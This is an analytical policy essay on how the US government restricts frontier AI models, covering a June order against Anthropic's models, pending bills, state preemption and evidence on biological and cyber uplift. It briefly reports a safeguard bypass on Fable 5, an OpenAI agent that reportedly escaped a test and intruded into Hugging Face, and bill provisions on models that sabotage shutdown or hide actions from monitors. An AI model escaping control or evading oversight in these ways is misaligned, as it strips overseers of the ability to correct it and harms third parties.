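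Even a successful system would let some dangerous orders through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It calls for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen, and for 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent of companies screened and nine-tenths of those caught a dangerous order, a company chosen at random would stop the order 72 per cent of the time. A buyer who tried three companies would have about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would fill it.

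The buyer would also take a considerable risk, because a flagged order can lead to a report to the FBI. The buyer has only a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at the first company, before anyone raises an alarm. This deterrent works only if buyers can't tell which companies are lax, and Monrad and colleagues make that uncertainty one of their targets. The November policy may undermine the deterrent, because federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers have certificates, and anyone else who sees the list can work out which don't.

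## The case for keeping the power under tighter legal limits

Some critics of the government's actions in June want Congress to keep the power behind them but limit it by law. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, who calls the new arrangements licensing in all but name, accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model and that the controls on Anthropic "may have been legitimate". He objects that no public law set the terms. He wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model for a limited time if it discloses the restriction and can be made to defend it in court. He also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the government used, and would cover open-weight models too.

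The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, published a similar proposal soon after Fable 5 returned. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

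### Objections to the June order

Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with Lutnick's first letter, according to the Atlantic Council, and the government never publicly named a specific threat. The two sides negotiated the end of the controls in private. A competitor that finds a flaw in its own safeguards therefore can't tell whether officials will treat the flaw as something to fix or as a national emergency. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for distinguishing the two, and to specify which capabilities prompt a review, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

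Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's best model but allows a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family has invested. He also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before they let the public use it.

Anthropic's history with the administration shows why written reasons matter. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in litigation when Commerce acted. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, nobody outside the government can rule out that he was hostile to Anthropic, though this history doesn't prove it. Having to write the reasons down would help an honest official answer that suspicion.

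The administration could fix much of this by publishing rules, but the next president could cancel them. Even the current Commerce Department said when it lifted the controls that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). People who fear AI have as much reason as developers to want something firmer than rules, because a president who dismissed the danger could stop using the power altogether.

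The Atlantic Council also wants to divide the work among agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would examine models, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only if CAISI had issued a written finding that it posed a danger. CAISI would have to grow first, since it was short of money and had no confirmed director. Companies might also stop sharing information with CAISI if that information could get their models suspended.

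### The case for speed and secrecy

A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If someone has found a way to turn a public model into a hacking tool, attackers can use it the same night, so a process that takes weeks would come too late. Publishing the reasons could also show more attackers where to look.

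Precise legal thresholds can also miss dangers. A law written around biological weapons might not have covered a model that excelled at finding software flaws, whereas officials with broad discretion can respond to a danger nobody foresaw. They can also reverse a decision quickly. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, faster than most lawsuits would have moved. With open-weight models, even a short notice period could defeat the purpose of an order, because a developer that disagreed could publish the weights before the order took effect.

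These are good reasons to let officials act first and explain afterwards, but not to let them avoid explaining at all. Officials could have kept the technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards secret while telling the public what harm they feared and what Anthropic had to do to end the order. Courts can also handle urgent and secret matters. A special federal court already reviews surveillance requests in secret, and a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours.

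The urgency in June is in dispute. Anthropic said other models on the market could already do what researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. It had an interest in saying so, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Officials may have known something that the letter's signatories didn't, but even a congressional committee would struggle to check that without a written finding.

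### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, none of the proposals to regulate frontier models had become law. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict any that present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

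That phrase means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
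- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting at most 45 days. The developer would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in court, but could challenge a provisional one only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional.

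Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, but not emergency orders.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also count if nobody is hurt, for example if a system sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from a monitor.

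The AI Kill Switch Act exempts events during structured testing, which could be a serious gap. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before the AI software platform Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that the exemption covered even a real attack on somebody else.

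Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill in September but had published no text. It would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

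Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 18 September. The bill would make review before release compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models, so that it could test whether they would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, does not mention what would happen if a model did badly. The review would amount to a licence if the NSA could refuse permission, but otherwise it would mainly give officials a warning.

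Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it could foresee a risk that the model would soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

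Anthropic would gain a great deal from this bill, under which Lutnick could not have taken Fable 5 off the market with a letter. The bill would also override some state laws that bind the company. These benefits to Anthropic are a reason to read the bill closely, but not to dismiss it. Its numerical thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, and a judge's involvement would protect Anthropic's competitors too.

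| Proposal and status | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | Duration | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Congress within 3 days; public sees final orders, renewals and rescissions |
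| FRONTIER Act revision, reported November | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported | More incident reporting |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July | A "covered incident" that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order | No limit | Report to Congress; company notifies users where practicable |
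| Senate draft, no text published | Model judged unsafe | Federal government; extent of power undecided | Company can sue | Not reported | Not reported |
| American AI Security Act, introduced September | Planned release of a powerful model | NSA reviews; power to block not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Model open to the NSA |
| Anthropic's draft, shared privately | Near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Needed before any restriction | Not reported | Public safety plans and model reports |

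Other bills are much stricter or much weaker. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is created, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant supervision.

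Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

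### The June order under two of the bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would first have had to decide that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A way to make a model help with cyberattacks could qualify, but only if that help was not publicly available. If Anthropic was right that other models on sale offered the same help, Lutnick would have had a weak case.

He would also have had to describe the danger, set conditions for ending the order and identify any fix that would satisfy him. His actual letter gave no explanation and applied until further notice. He would have had to warn Anthropic and give it a chance to fix the fault, unless he explained in writing why the risk was too urgent for that. The hours of "begging" might have counted as a warning. Congress would have received a copy of the order by 15 June.

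Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have excluded all foreigners, because the Act lets the Secretary restrict access for "categories of persons". That exclusion is what forced Anthropic to shut out everyone. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so they would have fallen entirely within the Act's 45-day provisional period. Anthropic could have brought a constitutional claim, but no court could have considered whether the evidence justified the order. The public would probably have seen no official document until 26 June, when Lutnick partly lifted the restriction.

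The bill also has a loophole. Any federal official, including the President, could lawfully restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, but an official could try to avoid it by citing another reason or, as Lutnick did, by giving none. A court would then have to work out the real reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order. It requires an incident to have already occurred, and the reported problem was that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards, not that the model had acted on its own or caused a disaster. If the Amazon researchers found the fault through structured testing, the exemption would apply too. But the bill doesn't stop Commerce from using export controls instead, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter. Of the two bills, only the FRONTIER Act would have constrained him.

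### Replacing state laws

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all preempt some state laws. A preempted law stays in the state's code, but the state can't enforce it. For a developer, this is much like repeal, although the legislature that passed the law never voted to end it.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The sponsors clearly intend the ban to cover laws already in force, though a state might argue that the word "new" exempts them. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

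New York's legislature first proposed banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models. A state law that did only that seems to fall outside all three subjects. If so, a state could ban a release but couldn't require a safety report about it, which the sponsors can hardly have intended.

On paper, the federal duties would be stricter than state law in some ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report most critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty of $1 million would apply to each day of a violation. State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue under the federal law. But states could no longer add to these duties if new dangers appeared and Congress did nothing.

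In a September letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders to let states go beyond the federal minimum. They object to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act came from a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that larger draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

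Supporters of a single national rule argue that fifty sets of requirements could conflict, and that Google or Microsoft can afford the lawyers while a small laboratory can't. By March 2026 legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills on AI, according to Mills. A large state such as California can also end up setting the rules for everyone, since a company is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, and people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators.

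The argument about small laboratories is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because California reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, also found that most state measures deal with how people use AI. He would accept a narrow moratorium on state rules for developers, but would let states experiment with rules on use and learn from the results. The FRONTIER Act separates the two kinds of rules in roughly the same way.

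Trahan's reported revision would preempt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. This would meet the campaigners' main demand, but developers would lose much of the uniformity they want, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is stricter if, for example, one required faster reports and another required reports on more kinds of incident.

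### Expiry dates and regular reviews

A sunset clause is a possible compromise between people who fear that a restriction will outlive its purpose and people who fear having none. Under the Great American AI Act, federal preemption of state rules on how companies build models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That would have given Congress three years to show that its own rules work. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no expiration date.

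Expiry dates on individual orders make officials justify each extension. Renewal can still become routine, as it did with the emergency declarations that kept the export regulations in force. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act requires a new finding on current facts for each extension, and a developer can challenge that finding in court.

An expiry date on the whole statute is riskier, because Congress may fail to renew even a law that most members want. Lau and colleagues report that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorises surveillance of foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June after repeated deadlocks. Intelligence agencies expected to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under existing certifications, but a power to stop dangerous models might end as soon as its statute expired.

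Deadlock also leaves unnecessary laws in place when they have no expiry date. Let u be the probability that a law has become unnecessary by its expiry date, C the cost of keeping an unnecessary law, and H the harm from losing a necessary one. If Congress is equally likely to be deadlocked whether or not the law is still needed, a sunset clause is the better choice when u × C is greater than (1 − u) × H. With invented figures of $5 billion for C and $20 billion for H, the law would have to be more than 80 per cent likely to be unnecessary. The case for a sunset clause is weaker still if the AI industry lobbies against renewal, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

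Regular review keeps a law in force while officials reconsider it, so the law can't lapse by accident. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years of the thresholds that decide which models and companies it covers, but officials could only raise those thresholds, not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will need fewer calculations to build an equally dangerous model. Such a model could fall below the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and only Congress could extend the Act to cover it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security redefine the covered companies and systems every year, in either direction. That would keep the law up to date, but it would also let the official who can order a shutdown decide who is subject to one.

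## How much harm wider access adds

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that frontier AI can help people do harm. They disagree about how much harm it adds to what the same people could do with a search engine, an older model or a free hacking tool. This added harm is the marginal risk of access, and it is the most that a law restricting access can prevent.

### Estimating the difference

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Sayash Kapoor co-wrote, sets out a method in six steps. The analyst first identifies who would attack, with what resources and by what means, treating a lone hacker and a state agency as separate cases. The second and third steps are to describe how large the risk already is without the new technology and what defences exist. The fourth is to look for evidence of what the new access changes. The last two are to ask how easily defenders could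 respond and to state the assumptions so that other people can dispute them.

The paper applies the method to AI that searches for software flaws. In 2024 both attackers and defenders already had fuzzers and Metasploit, a free kit for practising break-ins. Kapoor and his co-authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search, so they judged the marginal risk low.

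They reached a much more worrying conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but it took skill. Once someone had adapted an open image model to depict a particular person, anyone could use it, and people were already doing so on a large scale. A new tool can therefore add harm even if an older one does the same thing, because it may let many more people do it.

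The paper reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, and six of them had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Their conclusions might still have been right, but those six studies alone couldn't show that open models had added to the danger.

Open-weight models need a stricter test because people can alter them after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers measure what a skilled, well-funded attacker could get out of a model after stripping its safeguards. Testing the model as released gives only a lower bound on this. They also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so this advice would constrain their own employer.

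### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through the main stages of producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and staff told them what to achieve but not how. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

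The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group was better.

The AI group did better at growing cells. In that group 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

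Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included pipetting and measuring RNA. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though they estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that it helped at least a little.

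By the same statistical model's estimate, AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing the whole core sequence by only 1.32, again with a wide interval. Multiplying three factors of 1.4 would wrongly suggest that the chance nearly triples, because success at one task is not independent of success at the next.

In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said one reason for the small effect was that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and novices couldn't tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

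AI helped far more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and just ten did the written tests, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

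Both studies used models from about mid-2025, and together they suggest that AI at that time gave novices a lot of knowledge but little practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI makes an untrained person competent at the actual work, so a correct answer on a screen doesn't count.

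In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40 per cent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 16 per cent. These errors are a good reason to be cautious about experts' estimates of p, the chance that one person causes a catastrophe, which both sides of the debate use.

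### What the trial can't settle

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the difference between the groups would probably not have been significant.

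The models have also improved. Hindustan Times describes a test of 322 questions about what to do when virus experiments go wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. Novices evidently weren't getting all the help the models could give, so uplift might rise simply because people learn to use AI better.

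But higher test scores don't prove that newer models would help in a laboratory. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, points out that OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early 2025. Participants in the trial had access to o3, and it didn't give them a virologist's laboratory skills.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and a determined attacker might persist for much longer.

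Anthropic made a more worrying claim in June 2026, in the system card (safety report) it released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's statement is consistent with the trial, because it concerns a model about a year newer and people with far more money and skill. Outsiders can't check a company's assessment of its own product as easily as a trial registered in advance, but there are independent reasons to take the statement seriously. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test and refine many more designs than before. An expert can also recognise the plausible but wrong answers that misled the novices.

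If the extra danger comes mainly from capable groups, keeping millions of novices away from a model would achieve little. Carefully vetting the few organisations with access to its unguarded version would matter much more. A well-funded group is also more likely than a lone novice to pass itself off as a legitimate customer.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, or a randomised laboratory trial of trained biologists using any model. For now, the evidence from 2025 supports only the conclusion that the models available that summer did not turn many beginners into competent virologists.

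### A simulated attack on a company

Cyber tests are easier to run than biological ones because the whole attack takes place on computers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

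AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which each test a single hacking skill. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzle at that level.

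In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance more than a third of the time. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, provides better evidence. The earlier version had failed to complete it, and the newer one succeeded in three of ten attempts.

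Other results suggest rapid progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

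The simulated company had no security staff watching the network and lacked many common defensive tools. The test didn't penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a real company, one alarm might lead someone to disconnect the affected machines and end the attack at step five. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended companies once someone had got it into their networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

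Even this limited conclusion is serious, because many real organisations are small and poorly defended. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more computing might therefore do better than the published results.

For the marginal-risk method, the main gap is the lack of a human comparison. AISI measured what the model could do, but not how much more a criminal could do with it than with existing tools. A skilled hacking group might complete The Last Ones without AI. The extra risk would then come from people who lack such skills, or from one group being able to attack more companies at once.

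### Was Fable 5 unusually dangerous?

The dispute over Commerce's June 2026 order was about the method's fourth step, the evidence of what new access changes. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were meant to prevent, and officials feared that attackers could do the same. In the worst case, the safeguards would have failed completely and given the public something close to Mythos 5.

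The more than 100 experts who signed the open letter supported Anthropic's reply that other models could already do the same. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the effort, and the signatories included security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

The signatories accepted that models of the Mythos class could find flaws and produce working attacks, but called them "not uniquely good" at it, as SC Media reports. In their view, the technique that alarmed officials had only let people use Fable 5 to review code for security problems. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could do the same.

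In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the disputed ability was writing a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on a proof of concept, and defenders use it to understand what to repair. He said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn one into a fully automated attack. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and tell it to find every security bug.

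If Stamos is right, the case against restricting Fable 5 is strong, but his distinction undermines part of the letter. The signatories asked Lutnick to lift the controls on both models, and according to Stamos, Mythos 5 could do something that Fable 5 couldn't. The version of Mythos that AISI tested in May also outperformed GPT-5.5, which suggests that the Mythos line was ahead of its competitors. The claim that such abilities were already available is therefore much more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5.

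The technique would support the letter if it unlocked only code review, and the government if it unlocked most of what Mythos 5 could do. Officials have published no evidence that it unlocked that much. Anthropic said that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal way round its safeguards, according to CyberScoop. The company had an obvious interest in that result, and the Amazon researchers later found something the testers had missed or thought unimportant. Still, on the public evidence, Anthropic and the signatories have the better argument about Fable 5.

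### When every model is the excuse for the next

The reply that a capability is already available compares a new model with existing ones, so it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new release adds 10 per cent to the risk left by the one before, every developer can say that its model makes little difference, yet after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and advises governments and companies to set a tolerable level of total risk first.

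According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many companies have no shared baseline for measuring added risk and often compare their models with those of competitors, so the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns especially against judging a new open-weight model by its developer's previous one, because nobody can withdraw either model.

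A fixed baseline could in principle justify restricting Fable 5 even if GPT-5.5 was just as capable, because both could be too dangerous. But then the government should also have restricted GPT-5.5, which was on sale throughout June. It could not have restricted copies of Kimi 2.7 that people had already downloaded. The boiling-frog argument supports a general rule that treats equally capable models alike, but Lutnick's letter covered only one company.

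A fixed baseline can also favour release, because the total risk may stay the same or fall if hospitals improve their security as models improve. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their threshold, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended country and too dangerous in a less protected one.

### What defenders gain

Wider access also prevents some harm, so estimates of its added harm have to subtract that amount. Security teams already use AI to prevent harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites research in which language models expanded the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source software for bugs, and notes that Google uses such models to help explain how malicious programs work.

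Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders these gains without giving attackers the same model. It has an advantage over releasing the model to everyone, because two people who use the same model tend to find many of the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 60 of them. If vetted defenders find and repair 50 before anyone else gets the model, an attacker who later uses it has only ten left to find. Without the head start, the attacker and the defenders would be looking for all 60 at the same time.

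In practice the overlap would be smaller, since a model doesn't find exactly the same flaws each time. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until customers install a repair. A Glasswing member that found 1,000 flaws and repaired 100 would have done less for the public than one that found 200 and repaired them all. Its list of 900 unrepaired flaws would also be a target for theft.

Stamos told Axios that defenders were racing to fix bugs "as fast as possible", but he didn't say how many flaws they had found or repaired, so it is hard to measure what defenders lost when Anthropic shut both models down in June. The signatories were probably right that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, at least if attackers could do the same work with Kimi 2.7. But defenders could have used Kimi too, so the argument that Fable 5 was safe is also a reason to think that losing it hurt them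 less. Losing Mythos 5 hurt its approved users more, because by Stamos's account no model outside the Mythos line could replace it.

Restricted access also leaves out most defenders. A hospital with an unusual, outdated records system benefits only if somebody with access happens to look at it. Z.AI tried to widen access gradually with its model GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

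### Results that would change minds

For biology, the most useful measurement would be a larger repeat of Active Site's trial, using current models. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 640 participants, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The new trial should also include trained biologists, since Anthropic's warning concerns capable groups.

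Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked what their estimate would be if a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent.

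If the disaster costs $1 trillion, an increase in risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent adds about $4 billion a year in expected losses. The law in the earlier example costs $5 billion a year, so it would cost a little more than it saved even if it prevented the whole increase. A fivefold uplift would make a cheap restriction clearly worthwhile but would not justify every expensive one. People who put a much higher value on preventing the worst pandemics would still disagree about the expensive ones.

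The forecasters didn't expect uplift on that scale soon. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core sequence in a 2026 trial, and 11 per cent in 2030. If a large trial with current models again found almost no uplift, for biologists as well as beginners, the biological case for keeping these models from the public would be much weaker. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could run such a trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because of those commitments, a trial of the two companies' models would need independent judges.

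AISI plans to test models' cyber capabilities against networks with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks. It could add the missing comparison by giving some human teams ordinary hacking tools and others the same tools plus a frontier model. Finding that the model made little difference against live defenders would give critics of the restrictions much better evidence than an open letter. But if the model let inexperienced teams take over well-defended networks, those critics would have to explain why the public should have it.

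A smaller experiment could help resolve the argument over Fable 5. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could give the same set of flawed programs to Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed, to GPT-5.5 and to Kimi 2.7, then publish the scores but not the bypass technique. The order had little to protect if Kimi matched Fable 5, but if Fable 5 did far better than both other models, the signatories were wrong about the fact their letter depended on.

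## How much time restrictions buy

American controls on AI chips are the longest test so far of whether a restriction can hold back a capable rival in AI. They have applied to China since October 2022, but the government has rewritten them so often that no version has had long to work.

### The first two rules

The first rule appeared on 7 October 2022. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, recounts that the rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800.

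Commerce closed that gap a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which restricts chips based on their computing performance, regardless of connection speed.

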